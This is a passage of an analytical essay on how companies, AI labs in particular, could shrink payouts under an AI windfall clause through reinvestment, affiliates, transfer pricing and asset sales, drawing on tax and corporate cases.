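Managers don't always act in the shareholders' interest, and a payout based on profit makes everything they buy cheaper. Above the 1% line, a lavish $10 billion headquarters costs the shareholders $8 billion and reduces the payout to the distributor by $2 billion, although depreciation spreads this over many years. The same discount applies to spending that buys the founders influence or control. But a 20% discount is not a huge temptation, and a manager willing to waste $8 billion of the shareholders' money would probably have been willing to waste $10 billion.

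During the world wars, many governments taxed excess profits at far higher rates. They usually defined excess profit as profit above a company's pre-war average or above a set percentage of its capital. Hebous and colleagues give the British rate as 80% in 1918 and report American rates between 30% and 95% from 1940 to 1943. At 95%, a dollar of deductible spending costs shareholders only five cents. If companies could easily avoid a payout by spending more, we would expect them to have done so under these taxes.

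Some wartime companies may have wasted a good deal, but their profits did not disappear. According to figures that Hebous and colleagues cite, the average British return on equity before tax rose from about 10% in 1910–1914 to almost 26% in 1915–1918. The excess profits tax provided 32% of British government revenue in 1918, and its American successor provided about 22% of federal receipts in 1943. This is encouraging for a clause whose highest likely rate is 20%, but the comparison is loose because a wartime shell manufacturer had less scope to spend its profits on research than an AI company would have, and its government could ration materials and change the tax at will.

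A windfall clause should avoid one feature of the wartime taxes. Under the 1918 act, an American company could earn 8% on its capital before it owed the excess-profits tax. Hebous and colleagues explain that if the exempt return is higher than what capital really costs, a company gains by adding capital that isn't worth having. Somebody negotiating a windfall clause might well propose such an exemption, because it seems a fair way to protect ordinary investment.

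For instance, suppose a clause exempts a 10% return on capital, but investors require only 6%. The company builds a $1 trillion plant that earns $55 billion a year, $5 billion less than investors require. But the plant also exempts $100 billion of profit, so the profit that counts under the clause falls by $45 billion and the payout falls by $9 billion. Shareholders therefore gain $64 billion, which is $4 billion more than they require. A utility has a similar incentive to build when a regulator lets it earn a generous fixed percentage on its capital. O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets avoid this problem because the exempt amount depends on GWP, not on how much capital the company has.

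### The British levy on oil and gas profits

The best recent evidence on reinvestment comes from the United Kingdom's Energy Profits Levy, which the government announced in May 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up fuel prices. The levy added 25 percentage points to the existing 40% tax on profits from British oil and gas. The government worried that this would discourage investment, so it let companies immediately deduct the full cost of what they invested plus an extra 80%, or £1.80 for every £1. A minister told MPs that a company would save 91p in tax for each £1 it invested and that overall investment would rise, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Energy Levy Bill passes, but MPs unhappy with generous investment allowance*.

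The 91p came from three taxes. The levy contributed 45p, which is 25% of £1.80. The main tax on oil and gas profits contributed 30p, and a 10% supplementary charge with its own extra allowance contributed about 16p. The company therefore bore only about 9p of each £1.

This was much more generous than a silent partnership. The government bore 91% of the cost of a new project and took 65% of the returns while the levy lasted, or 40% after it ended. Leaving aside the conditions on each relief, a £100 million project cost the company £8.75 million after tax. It would break even if its returns were worth £25 million before tax, or less than £15 million if they came after the levy had expired. Under a windfall clause that simply expensed the cost, the company would bear 80% of it, so a project could not break even on returns so far below its cost unless the drafters added an allowance on top.

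Critics disliked the allowance for different reasons. Tax Policy Associates (2022) called it "pure deadweight cost", meaning relief for investment that companies would have made anyway. If so, the allowance gave money away without causing any extra drilling. The New Economics Foundation, a campaigning think tank, argued in *The windfall tax was supposed to rein in fossil fuel profits* (2023) that the loophole had saved companies billions while encouraging them to pump more fossil fuel. A distributor would lose in either case, but only the second criticism is about companies changing what they build.

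Shell became the best-known case. The BBC's *Shell pays no UK windfall tax despite profits jump* reports that the company invested $400 million in the UK in the third quarter of 2022. Its finance chief, Sinead Gorman, said Shell had no profits to tax because it was investing more heavily. If all $400 million qualified for the allowance, it would have sheltered $720 million of profit from the levy. The BBC also notes that oil companies had reduced their British tax bills by deducting losses and the cost of dismantling old platforms, so the new investment may not fully explain why Shell paid no levy.

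Shell did pay something later. Argus Media reports that Shell paid about $100 million towards the levy in 2022 and expected to pay more than $500 million for 2023. Changes to the levy, rather than postponed payment, could explain much of that increase. The rate rose from 25% to 35% at the start of 2023, and the levy applied for all of that year but only about seven months of 2022. Those two changes alone would have multiplied the bill by 2.4. Morningstar puts Shell's 2022 payment slightly higher, at $134 million, and says that BP expected to pay $700 million although its profits were lower. Both companies earn most of their money outside the UK, so the difference between their payments is weak evidence of which was better at avoiding the levy.

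The levy has raised more than £11 billion since May 2022 despite the allowance, according to a Treasury answer in the UK Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2025). The government had been asked to compare this revenue with the value of the reliefs, but the Treasury gave no total for them and said it did not have estimates for every relief. Without that total, nobody can say how much the levy would have raised if there had been no allowance, or how much of the difference was only delayed.

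The UK government eventually abolished the allowance for spending from November 2024. It had already cut the allowance from 80% to 29%, but because the levy's rate had gone up to 35%, each pound of investment still saved 45p. The government's *Changes to the Energy (Oil and Gas) Profits Levy* described such allowances as "unjustifiably generous". The government also postponed the levy's end date twice, from December 2025 to March 2028 and then to March 2030, which would have disappointed any company that had invested in the hope of collecting its returns after the levy expired.

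A distributor could do none of this, because it would need the signatory's consent to remove an overgenerous allowance for reinvestment from its contract. The same mistake could therefore cost it most of what it would ever have received, rather than the couple of years of revenue that the British government lost.

### Waiting for money that never comes

Even when every project earns a good return, the distributor benefits only if the company stops reinvesting at some point. Suppose the company spends its entire $1.8 trillion above the 1% line on research every year, so that it only owes $10.8 billion each year. If the research earns 10% a year, the $360 billion the distributor missed in the first year is worth $934 billion after ten years and $2.4 trillion after twenty. The distributor has lost nothing on paper, but it hasn't received any of this money.

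A company cannot postpone the payout forever by reinvesting. If its profits grew at 10% a year while the world economy grew more slowly, it would eventually earn more than the whole world produces. Well before then, it would run out of research that returned 10% and have to either make the payout or start wasting money. But that could take decades, and O'Keefe and colleagues' clause sets no deadline.

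Some governments accept similar delays from oil and mining companies. Hebous and colleagues count at least 32 countries with excess profit taxes on extraction, mostly based on cash flow. Companies start paying these taxes once a project has earned back its costs plus a set return. Australia lets companies carry losses forward with interest, at five percentage points above the long-term bond rate. The delay is tolerable partly because these taxes typically apply to each project separately, and an oil field eventually runs out. An AI company can deduct the research for its next model from the profits of its last one, and can do this again with each new model. Treating each model as a separate project would be unworkable because models share so much of their research.

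The people the clause is meant to help may also be unable to wait. O'Keefe and colleagues hope it could act as a sort of insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. A payment in twenty years is little use to somebody who is out of work at fifty, even if the sum has grown at 10% a year. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that some of the clause's benefits, such as preventing a lasting concentration of wealth and power, shouldn't be discounted at the rate shareholders use. Waiting adds to that concentration because the company gets richer and more powerful in the meantime, even though a distributor with long-term aims could use a larger sum later.

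Waiting is also risky. The signatory could reorganise itself or sell its best assets before it pays, or a court could decide that the promise was never binding. If there is a 5% chance each year that something like this ends the clause, a payout postponed for ten years has about a 60% chance of arriving. A return of 10% on the company's research does not compensate the distributor for that risk, unless the company would have faced it too.

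### Telling useful spending from needless spending

A company that reinvests everything may just be trying to survive. If its rivals are spending $1 trillion a year on better models and it stops, it could lose its customers within a year or two. O'Keefe and colleagues want a clause to avoid forcing a signatory to cut reinvestment to unacceptably low levels. They point out that such cuts could also hurt economic growth, since a company this large would make up a significant part of the world economy. But they also say that a company earning more than 1% of GWP could still afford enormous investments. In the running example, the company has $2.63 trillion left after the payout, before tax, so the payout alone is unlikely to leave it short of research money.

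Competition also makes waste hard to recognise. Suppose the company earns $3 trillion this year, spends $1 trillion on research, and earns $3 trillion again next year. If profit would have fallen to $1 trillion without the research, the research was worth $2 trillion, even though an outsider might conclude that it achieved nothing. To judge the spending fairly, the distributor needs to know what profit would have been without it, and probably only the company can estimate that well.

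The most sensible test is probably whether the company would have approved the project if it had owed nothing under the clause. This follows from Devereux's result that, with expensing and a constant rate, the company should make the same decision with or without the clause. A project that makes sense only because it reduces the payout can therefore be called needless. The distributor could ask to see the forecasts that the board used when it approved the spending. For the research that cost $1 trillion and returned $850 billion, an honest forecast would have shown a loss of $150 billion before any saving on the payout.

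But managers would know about the test when they wrote the forecast. They could predict a return of $1.05 trillion instead, and since research is so uncertain, nobody could prove they didn't believe it. Comparing forecasts with results over many projects would help a little, as would comparing the signatory with rivals that had not signed. If the signatory's research spending jumped whenever its profit crossed the 1% line and its rivals' spending did not, it would have to explain why. It could still answer that it has the most money to spend, and the best ideas to spend it on, in a very profitable year.

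Changing the rule would be easier than catching the managers. The clause could spread research costs over five years, as the accounts already do with equipment, however the company reports them to its shareholders. With $1 trillion of research, the first-year payout would then be $330.8 billion instead of $170.8 billion. If the windfall ended after that year and the company then stayed in the 1% bracket, the research would save it $48 billion in total rather than $200 billion, so the company would have much less to gain from gold-plating.

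This would discourage some useful research, because a project would have to return about $1.04 in present value for each dollar spent, instead of $1. Hebous and colleagues cite studies which find that tax relief tied to spending is a relatively effective way to encourage research that benefits other people, and spreading the cost would weaken that relief. But O'Keefe and colleagues note that innovation can also harm the public, so a little less of it is not always bad. A penalty of four cents per dollar on research at a company this profitable seems acceptable in exchange for keeping most of the payout on time.

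Spreading research costs would not stop a company from reinvesting forever, so the distributor would probably also want a minimum annual payment, perhaps a fixed share of profit before research costs. Both rules depend on a reliable figure for research spending. At an AI company, the same engineers may improve a model and keep it running for customers. A signatory that had to spread its research costs would have an incentive to classify more of their work as running the model.

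## Which companies count: subsidiaries, affiliates and common owners

Reinvestment lowers the payout only if the company spends the money. Letting another company earn the profit may be much cheaper. In the running example, one company could own the data centres, another could hold the patents and a third could sell the service to customers. Lawyers can set up companies like these within days. How much the signatory owes then depends on which of these companies count under the clause.

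O'Keefe and colleagues give three replies to the worry that a signatory will assign its profits to a related company. First, the clause could bind the parent company and cover all of its subsidiaries. Second, the parent's accounts should already include the earnings of every majority-owned subsidiary. Third, moving profits away to escape a debt might break the law, either as a fraudulent transfer, which creditors can ask a court to undo, or as a failure to perform the contract in good faith. The first two replies mostly involve adding up accounts, and they work well for companies the signatory controls. The third depends on how a court would judge the facts.

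### Moving profit inside the group

Suppose the signatory sells its patents cheaply to an Irish subsidiary and then pays it $1 trillion a year to use them. The signatory's own profit falls to $2 trillion and the subsidiary's rises to $1 trillion. Consolidated profit is still $3 trillion, so the group still owes $370.8 billion.

A company couldn't avoid the payout by splitting its profit among subsidiaries if the clause counted the combined profit of the parent and all its subsidiaries, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest. If the clause applied to each company separately, twenty-five subsidiaries that each earned $120 billion would owe nothing. The drafters should take the combined profit from consolidated accounts, which remove payments between members of the group. Otherwise, if a subsidiary earned $1 trillion and paid it to the parent as a dividend, adding up each company's own profit would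 count that trillion twice.

The price that one affiliate charges another is called a transfer price, and much international tax avoidance relies on manipulating it. Countries mostly tax the profit a company reports within their borders, so a group pays less tax if its companies in high-tax countries sell cheaply to its companies in low-tax countries and buy from them at high prices. The group can do the same with interest on internal loans, or with royalties on patents and algorithms it has moved to a tax haven. Tax authorities try to prevent this with the arm's-length principle, which requires affiliates to charge each other what they would charge an unrelated company.

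Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, estimate that multinational companies shifted $1.038 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profit that companies booked outside their home countries, up from 4% in 1975. Gidron and colleagues compare the ratio of profits to wages at foreign-owned and local companies, and treat the excess at foreign-owned ones as shifted profit. In Ireland in 2015, for example, foreign-owned companies reported about eight dollars of profit for each dollar of wages, while local companies reported about fifty cents. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have similar ratios, but the paper cites earlier work which found that differences in equipment, industry and research spending do not explain the gap.

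Oil, gas and mining companies are a closer comparison for the windfall clause, because a jump in world prices can multiply their profits in a year. *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2026) followed 77 corporate groups in these industries across 206 countries. The groups booked 24% of their profits in countries where they extract nothing (an earlier draft, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025, put this share at about a third). Tax havens received 12% of profits on average, but about 20% of the extra profits from a price rise.

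If the clause uses consolidated profit, a distributor can largely ignore these findings. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler calculated the 20 cents as a share of each extra dollar of the group's consolidated profit, so the figure the clause would use already includes the money in tax havens. Governments lose revenue because each can usually tax only the profit booked in its own country, but a distributor would count the group's profit wherever it is booked.

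*When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (Chiocchetti, Moreau-Kastler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments copy this feature and base windfall taxes on consolidated global profit, or else base them on gains in market value. It reports that France expected about €200 million from its 2022 windfall levy but collected €69 million. Profit shifting may explain only part of the shortfall, since forecasts can miss for many reasons.

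### Where consolidation stops

Accountants generally consolidate a company only if the parent controls it. If the parent has a large minority stake, they usually add just the parent's share of the profit. If the parent has no stake, they add nothing, even when the two companies have exactly the same shareholders.

Suppose a separate company earns $1 trillion of the running example's $3 trillion profit. The signatory owns 40% of that company, and the signatory's shareholders own the other 60% directly. The signatory counts its remaining $2 trillion of profit plus $400 billion from its stake, for a total of $2.4 trillion, so it owes $250.8 billion instead of $370.8 billion. Its shareholders still own everything they owned before, but they are $120 billion a year better off.

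The table shows what the signatory owes, in billions of dollars, for different stakes in the separate company, assuming the signatory's shareholders own the rest.

| Signatory's stake | Counted profit | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 370.8 |
| 51% | 3,000 | 370.8 |
| 49% | 2,490 | 268.8 |
| 40% | 2,400 | 250.8 |
| None | 2,000 | 170.8 |

The amount a signatory owes can drop sharply when its stake in another company falls from 51% to 49%. While it has control, its consolidated accounts include all of that company's pre-tax profit, even the part that belongs to other owners. Once it loses control, it counts only its own share. Selling 2% of the company could save it $102 billion a year. The windfall function has no sudden steps in the total owed, but the accounting rules create one. The real step might be even larger, because accountants usually record a minority share of profit after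 the other company has paid its own income tax.

A founder could go further and have no parent company. Suppose one person directly owns three companies that earn $1 trillion each. Nobody has to prepare joint accounts for them, because their shared owner is a person rather than a company. If all three have signed a clause, each owes 1% of the $880 billion it earned above the first threshold, or $8.8 billion, for a total of $26.4 billion. If only one has signed, the distributor gets $8.8 billion.

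Three unconnected signatories with the same profits would also owe $26.4 billion, but the clause would then be working as intended, because no single company or owner would have $3 trillion. The distributor has to know who owns the three companies to tell whether $26.4 billion is the right amount, and their income statements might not show this.

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in a footnote, where they mention "siblings" as well as subsidiaries and suggest that the clause could apply to any affiliates of the signatory. That would cover a much wider group of companies than consolidated accounts do, but they don't define an affiliate or explain how the clause would bind a company that never signed it.

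### Prices that carry profit across the line

A signatory needs a transaction to move profit to another company, so transfer prices become important again if that company is outside the clause. Suppose the signatory licenses its best model to a company with the same owners for $100 billion a year, when an unrelated company would have paid $400 billion. The other company sells the service to the public and keeps the extra $300 billion, which lowers the signatory's payout by $60 billion.

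The distributor could insist on arm's-length prices, but it would need to know what an unrelated company would have paid. AI companies publish prices for using their models over the internet, but hardly any deals are comparable to an exclusive licence to the world's most capable model. Gidron and colleagues note that for intangible property the arm's-length principle is often not well defined even in theory. They also cite studies suggesting that stricter enforcement of transfer prices mainly creates more work for tax professionals.

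A signatory can overpay as well as undercharge. It might buy patents worth $50 billion from its founder for $350 billion. The founder receives an extra $300 billion, which the signatory would otherwise have had to pay as a dividend. Unlike a dividend, the cost of the patents lowers profit as the signatory writes it off. If it does so evenly over ten years, the extra $300 billion would lower profit by $30 billion a year and the payout by $6 billion a year. An auditor might treat the overpayment as a dividend, but would need a reliable valuation of the patents to notice it.

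Other shareholders may be a better safeguard than the auditor. If the founder owns 40% of the signatory, the other shareholders bear $180 billion of the overpayment but get only $36 billion of the $60 billion saved, so they have good reason to sue. But nobody will complain if the founder owns the whole company, or if the signatory buys assets from all its shareholders in proportion to their holdings. The same is true of the cheap licence. The scheme is safer for the people running it when the two companies' ownership matches more closely.

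The tax evidence is more useful when the clause doesn't cover the company that receives the profit. According to Chiocchetti and colleagues, extractive groups pay an effective tax rate of about 33% in the countries where they extract and about 6% in tax havens. Moving a dollar of profit to a haven saves them roughly 27 cents, fairly close to the 20 cents a signatory would save.

The extractive companies also responded to windfalls in a way that the usual theory does not predict. In that theory, profit gets harder to hide as the amount grows, but a company with more real business has more places to hide it. If a company moves an amount s, the cost is

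γs²/2K

where K measures its real operations and γ measures how hard profit is to hide. The company keeps moving profit until hiding another dollar costs as much as the tax it saves, T. This gives s = TK/γ, a formula in which profit does not appear. If an oil company's profit doubles because the oil price has risen, and its wells and staff stay the same, it should move the same number of dollars as before. The share it moves should therefore halve.

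Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler found that when a group's profit rose by 10%, the share booked in tax havens rose by about one percentage point. To fit this result, they assumed that hiding a given amount costs less as profit rises, either because large profits give the company more ways to move money or because governments don't keep up. They also found that affiliates in tax havens gained from booms without absorbing losses in downturns. If an AI company's profits grow much faster than its workforce, as they might, the distributor shouldn't expect the proportion that escapes to shrink as the windfall gets bigger, and it should watch for a signatory that pays for the failed research while a sister company sells the successful models.

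### Nursing homes with the same owners

American nursing homes provide some of the best evidence on companies that share an owner. Governments pay for most nursing-home care and base their payments partly on reported costs, so an owner has reason to make a home look less profitable than it is. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski, 2024) uses data from Illinois, where homes must report their dealings with related companies. Economists use "tunnelling" to mean moving profit from one company to another through such dealings.

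A nursing home's owner might sell its building to a second company he owns, then have the home rent it back. Gandhi and Olenski found that when homes began renting from a related company, their property costs rose by an average of $1,744 per bed per year, or 42% of the average cost. Homes that began paying a related management company spent an extra $1,124 per bed, or about 25%. The building and the owner were the same as before, and Gandhi and Olenski found little sign that care or operations had changed. They concluded that the extra payments were hidden profit, and that the industry had hidden 68% of its profits this way in 2019.

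If the signatory in the running example hid the same share, it would report $960 billion instead of $3 trillion and owe $8.4 billion. These figures are not a forecast.

 

Nursing home owners also wanted to protect their buildings from malpractice claims, and a large listed company has outside shareholders who would resist insiders moving profits to their own companies. A third of the yearly reports in the data showed no dealings with related companies. Still, the owners who did hide profits needed only rent and management fees to do it, and an AI company pays both.

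### Insurers that pay their own doctors

American health insurers face a cap on their margins. They must spend at least 80% of premiums on patient care, or 85% for large-group plans, and refund any shortfall to their members. An insurer that collects $100 billion from large-group plans and spends $80 billion on care owes a refund of $5 billion. If it owns clinics and pays them $5 billion more for the same treatment, it reaches 85% and owes nothing, and the clinics keep the $5 billion as profit.

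*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) looked for signs of this at UnitedHealth Group, which owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and the medical business Optum. According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's doctors 62% more than rival insurers did, but it also paid other doctors 38% more. Dividing 1.62 by 1.38 gives a premium for Optum of about 17%. Where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market, the premium was 61%. The cap is most likely to bind in those markets, because weak competition lets an insurer charge more.

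The evidence is suggestive but limited. Payments from UnitedHealthcare to Optum made up less than 0.2% of the sample, and the study covered only some procedures. UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and said it pays Optum in line with other providers. Arnold and Fulton acknowledge that the higher prices could be an attempt to drive out rival medical practices.

Common ownership at least gives companies a clear opportunity to move profits between affiliates. Becker's *The hidden economics of payer-owned medicine* reports that Optum Health took in $100.5 billion in 2025, 63% of it from UnitedHealth's own insurance plans. AIR (2026), a research organisation, notes that regulations generally assume insurers and medical providers are separate companies.

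A windfall clause that covered all of UnitedHealth Group would count the clinics' profits along with the insurer's. The margin cap misses the clinics' profits because it applies only to the insurance business. A windfall clause would have the same weakness if an AI laboratory signed it but its parent technology company did not. The parent could charge the laboratory high prices for computing and collect the windfall itself, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues want to bind the parent.

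### A share of the profits from *Bones*

The dispute over the television series *Bones* is legally closer to a windfall clause, because it concerned a private contract to share profits. Fox's studio made the series and had to share the profits with an executive producer, two of the stars and the novelist whose books inspired it. The studio licensed the series to Fox's own television network and to Hulu, a streaming service in which Fox owned 30%. Lower licence fees meant the studio had less profit to share.

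An arbitrator awarded the four participants $178.7 million in February 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fox hit with $179-million judgment in dispute over profits from ‘Bones’ TV*. The Daily Dot reports that one executive had signed one of the Hulu licences on behalf of both Fox and Hulu. The arbitrator wrote that the signs of self-dealing "leap off the page". Fox rejected the findings but did not contest the $50.2 million in actual damages. TheWrap's *Judge Overturns $128 Million ‘Bones’ Arbitration Judgment, Rules in Favor of Fox* reports that a judge later struck out about $128 million in punitive damages, leaving about $50 million in place.

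Hulu is the more instructive of the two customers. A clause based on Fox's consolidated profit would have counted the network's gains from a cheap licence, but only 30% of Hulu's. Fox would also have given most of the benefit to Hulu's other owners, so saving money on the participants' share may not have been its only motive. The participants won at least their actual damages, which is encouraging for a distributor. But their legal dispute had begun in 2015, and few contracts between affiliates will be signed by the same person for both sides.

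### Data centres that a company runs but does not own

AI companies already put important assets into companies they do not consolidate in their accounts. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than the cash their operations bring in. These companies are therefore turning to leases, joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles (companies set up to own one asset or carry out one project). Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these arrangements can obscure what a company might have to pay later.

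Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, belongs to a $27 billion joint venture. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, would own 80% of the venture and Meta would own 20%. Meta manages the construction and the property, and will rent the whole campus. It can leave after four years, but if it leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it guarantees part of the campus's value. Fortune (2025) reports that the structure lets Meta build the data centre without putting the full $27 billion of debt on its balance sheet. Meta later announced a similar venture with BlackRock in El Paso, also split 80/20.

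A reader of the announcement could reasonably think that Meta controls Hyperion, because Meta runs it, is its only tenant and bears some of the risk if its value falls. Meta's auditor seems to have found the question difficult. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) reports that the auditor listed the arrangement as a "key audit matter", a label for the parts of an audit that need the hardest judgements. A distributor that relied on consolidated accounts would be accepting whatever the company and its auditor decided.

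However, these ventures would probably cost a distributor very little. Outside investors put up most of Hyperion's money and expect a return, so the rent Meta pays them is a real cost, much like interest on a loan. If Meta deliberately overpaid, it would give Blue Owl's investors 80 cents of each extra dollar to save at most 20 cents under a windfall clause.

The calculation changes if the signatory's own shareholders buy the 80%. Suppose such a venture owns the data centres in the running example and charges $200 billion a year more than the market rent. The signatory's profit falls by $200 billion, but it gets $40 billion back through its 20% stake, so counted profit falls by $160 billion and the payout by $32 billion. The shareholders receive the other $160 billion directly. On paper the venture could look like Hyperion, with the same leases and the same split, so the distributor would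 have to ask who had invested in the funds.

### Drawing a wider boundary

The rules for the global minimum tax must also define which companies belong together. The tax is meant to ensure that large multinational groups pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. TaxWatch, a British research group, says it covers groups with annual consolidated revenue above €750 million. Using consolidated accounts avoids many disputes because they already identify the companies in each group. But a test based on them would seem to miss a founder who owns several companies with no common parent, since each company's revenue could stay below the threshold.

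The minimum tax also depends on how much profit a group earned in each country, so transfer prices inside the group still affect it. Those prices don't have to matter for a windfall clause, but companies outside the group are harder to deal with, and the minimum tax offers little help there.

One remedy is to define affiliates by control instead of by accounts. Gidron and colleagues quote a European statistical manual that describes control as the ability to determine a company's general policy, if necessary by choosing its directors. Somebody can have that ability with less than half the shares if, for instance, some shares carry extra votes. The clause could then add together the profits of all companies controlled by the same company, person or family. For the founder with three companies, the total would be $3 trillion and the payout $370.8 billion.

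Somebody has to pay that amount, though, and a contract doesn't normally bind companies that haven't signed it. The clause could make the signatory pay for its affiliates' profits too, but this may be very unfair to shareholders who don't own the affiliates. Suppose a founder owns 30% of a signatory that earns $2 trillion, and all of a second company that earns $1 trillion. Adding the second company's profit raises the signatory's payout by $200 billion. The signatory's other shareholders bear $140 billion of that, although they own none of the second company. Few boards with outside shareholders would accept such a term. It would be better if the founder and the second company signed too.

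A test based on shared ownership alone would also catch too many companies. Large investment funds own shares in most big listed companies, including direct competitors, but a fund with 8% of each competitor can't tell any of them to license its models cheaply to another. If overlapping shareholders were enough to make companies affiliates, the ten rivals that earn $300 billion each could count as one company earning $3 trillion, and together they would owe $370.8 billion instead of $18 billion.

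Watching the transactions between related companies might be more practical. The clause could bar the signatory from licensing its models, selling its computing or paying large fees to any company under the same control unless that company first joins the clause. For companies with many of the same shareholders but no common controller, it could require the signatory to disclose every large deal and let an independent valuer reset the price when calculating the payout. The founder could still hand the second company to a relative or a trusted friend, and the distributor would then have to prove who really controlled it.

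## What happens to the pledge when assets are sold or the company is restructured

A signatory could avoid any dispute about who controls its affiliates by selling its AI to an unrelated company. If the buyer has not signed a windfall clause, the AI's later earnings don't count toward the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that such a sale would gain the signatory's shareholders nothing. Their argument is strong for an AI that already makes windfall profits and is sold for cash, but much weaker for one that might make them later.

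### Why no price suits both sides

In their example, XYZ Corp. owns AI assets worth $X trillion, the present value of all the profit it expects from them. XYZ would owe two-thirds of that under the clause, so its shareholders would keep $X/3 trillion. (The highest rate in O'Keefe and colleagues' own brackets is 50%, but the exact fraction doesn't affect the argument.) If X is 3, the AI is worth $1 trillion to XYZ's shareholders and $3 trillion to a buyer that owes nothing, so any price in between looks like a good deal for both.

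The sale price, however, counts as XYZ's profit. If XYZ sells for $2 trillion, it owes two-thirds of that, and its shareholders keep about $667 billion instead of the $1 trillion they would keep without a sale. They break even only at $3 trillion, which is also the most the buyer would pay. Directors who accepted less would fail in their duty to shareholders. If another buyer could make better use of the AI and paid $4 trillion, the distributor would receive $2.67 trillion instead of $2 trillion.

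It seems right that nearly the whole price would be profit, because the profit on a sale is the price minus the asset's value in the seller's accounts, and an AI company that expenses its research records its models at very little. But accountants often report the sale of an entire line of business separately, as a discontinued operation, below pre-tax income. A clause that used only pre-tax income could miss the gain from such a sale, so the drafters should mention these gains by name.

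The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) describes a case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a board's duty to seek the best price reasonably available can apply to a sale of assets, even when nobody alleges that the defendants were on both sides of the deal. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to the distributor, so it protects the distributor only when a low price would also hurt the shareholders.

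### Ten years of profit in one

O'Keefe and colleagues' example also assumes that the distributor gets the same fraction of the sale price as of the profits it replaces. With brackets, the two fractions are rarely equal, and for a proven windfall the distributor gets a larger fraction of the sale price.

Suppose the AI in the running example will earn $3 trillion a year for ten years and then nothing, while GWP stays at $120 trillion. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth about $18.4 trillion today. If the signatory keeps the AI, it makes ten annual payouts of $370.8 billion, worth about $2.28 trillion today. If it sells the AI for $18.4 trillion, the whole amount counts as one year's profit, $6.4 trillion of it falls in the 50% bracket, and the signatory owes $5.39 trillion.

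Selling would therefore cost the shareholders about $3.1 trillion. To leave them no worse off, the buyer would have to pay roughly $24.7 trillion for something worth $18.4 trillion. A signatory in this position would keep its AI, or sell it for a yearly royalty that held each year's profit below the top bracket.

### Selling before anyone knows what it is worth

The brackets have the opposite effect when the windfall is still unlikely. If the same AI has only a 5% chance of success and will otherwise earn nothing, a fair price is 5% of $18.4 trillion, or $922 billion. A signatory that sells at that price and has no other profit that year owes 1% of the amount above $120 billion, or $8 billion. If it keeps the AI, it has a 5% chance of making payouts worth $2.28 trillion, so its expected payout is $114 billion. The sale therefore leaves its shareholders $106 billion better off, even though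 the buyer pays a fair price in cash and the signatory counts the full amount as profit.

This happens because the price is an average of one enormous outcome and many worthless ones. The signatory pays the rate for a moderately large profit, although the AI will never earn a moderately large profit. Here are the figures for different chances of success, in billions of dollars:

| Chance of a windfall at the time of sale | Fair price | Payout on the sale | Expected payout if kept, in today's money |
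|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 922 | 8 | 114 |
| 10% | 1,843 | 139 | 228 |
| 30% | 5,530 | 877 | 684 |
| 100% | 18,434 | 5,388 | 2,278 |

On these assumptions, a sale lowers the expected payout if the chance of a windfall is below about 16%. This threshold would be higher for a shorter windfall, because the sale would combine fewer years of profit into a single year.

An early sale also weakens the rule that directors must refuse a low price. In the 5% case, shareholders do as well by selling the AI for $815 billion as by keeping it, although it is worth $922 billion. A board that accepted $850 billion could truthfully tell a court that it had acted in the shareholders' interest. The buyer would get the AI for less than it is worth, at the distributor's expense.

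O'Keefe and colleagues might reply that a company rarely wants to sell its most promising technology, and most founders surely don't. Few buyers could pay $922 billion in cash, either. But a signatory's shareholders have an easier way to separate the AI from the pledge, which lets them keep the AI.

### Taking the price in shares

A large shareholder might believe that one of the signatory's business units has a 30% chance of making a windfall soon, while few others know or believe this. The shareholder could press the signatory to sell the unit to a second company that has no windfall clause, in exchange for shares in that company. The signatory would then distribute these shares to its own shareholders as a dividend, in proportion to their holdings.

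If other investors put the chance at 1%, they would value the unit at about $184 billion, and the signatory would owe roughly $0.6 billion on the sale. By the shareholder's own estimate, the unit is worth $5.5 trillion and the payout should be $877 billion. The seller's shareholders own part of the buyer, so each dollar of underpricing costs them only the part that goes to the buyer's other owners. At a 20% payout rate, the saving on the payout exceeds this loss if they own more than 80% of the buyer. At a 50% rate, they need to own only a little over half.

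If the buyer is a new company owned only by the signatory's shareholders, the sale price doesn't matter to them. The signatory can then skip the sale and give its shareholders the shares of a subsidiary that holds the AI, which is called a spin-off. If its accountants record those shares at the subsidiary's book value instead of what investors would pay for them, the signatory reports no profit from the transfer. The signatory's pledge remains in place, but the company that now holds the AI never made one.

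A clause that applies to every company under common control would cover a spin-off if one founder controlled both companies, but not if the original company had thousands of shareholders and no controlling owner. The legal limit on dividends is not much help either, because the signatory owes nothing before the windfall arrives, and the expected cost of an unlikely payout could look small beside its other assets.

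A distributor that sued would have to show that the unit was worth enough on the day of the transfer to trigger the clause. A judge might well hesitate to find that a single business unit with no profits would soon earn more than 1% of the world's output. If the windfall came two years later, the signatory could answer that nobody had known it was coming, which would be true of most of its shareholders. Even if the distributor won, it might struggle to recover anything from a buyer that had acted in good faith.

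The clause could at least require the signatory to count such a dividend at market value. If the new company's shares traded on a stock exchange, their price in the first weeks would settle most disputes about value. But the distributor would then receive only the amount shown in the table above. If the market correctly gave the AI a 5% chance of earning $3 trillion a year, the distributor would receive $8 billion, and it would get nothing more if the AI went on to earn that much.

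### Leaving the promise behind

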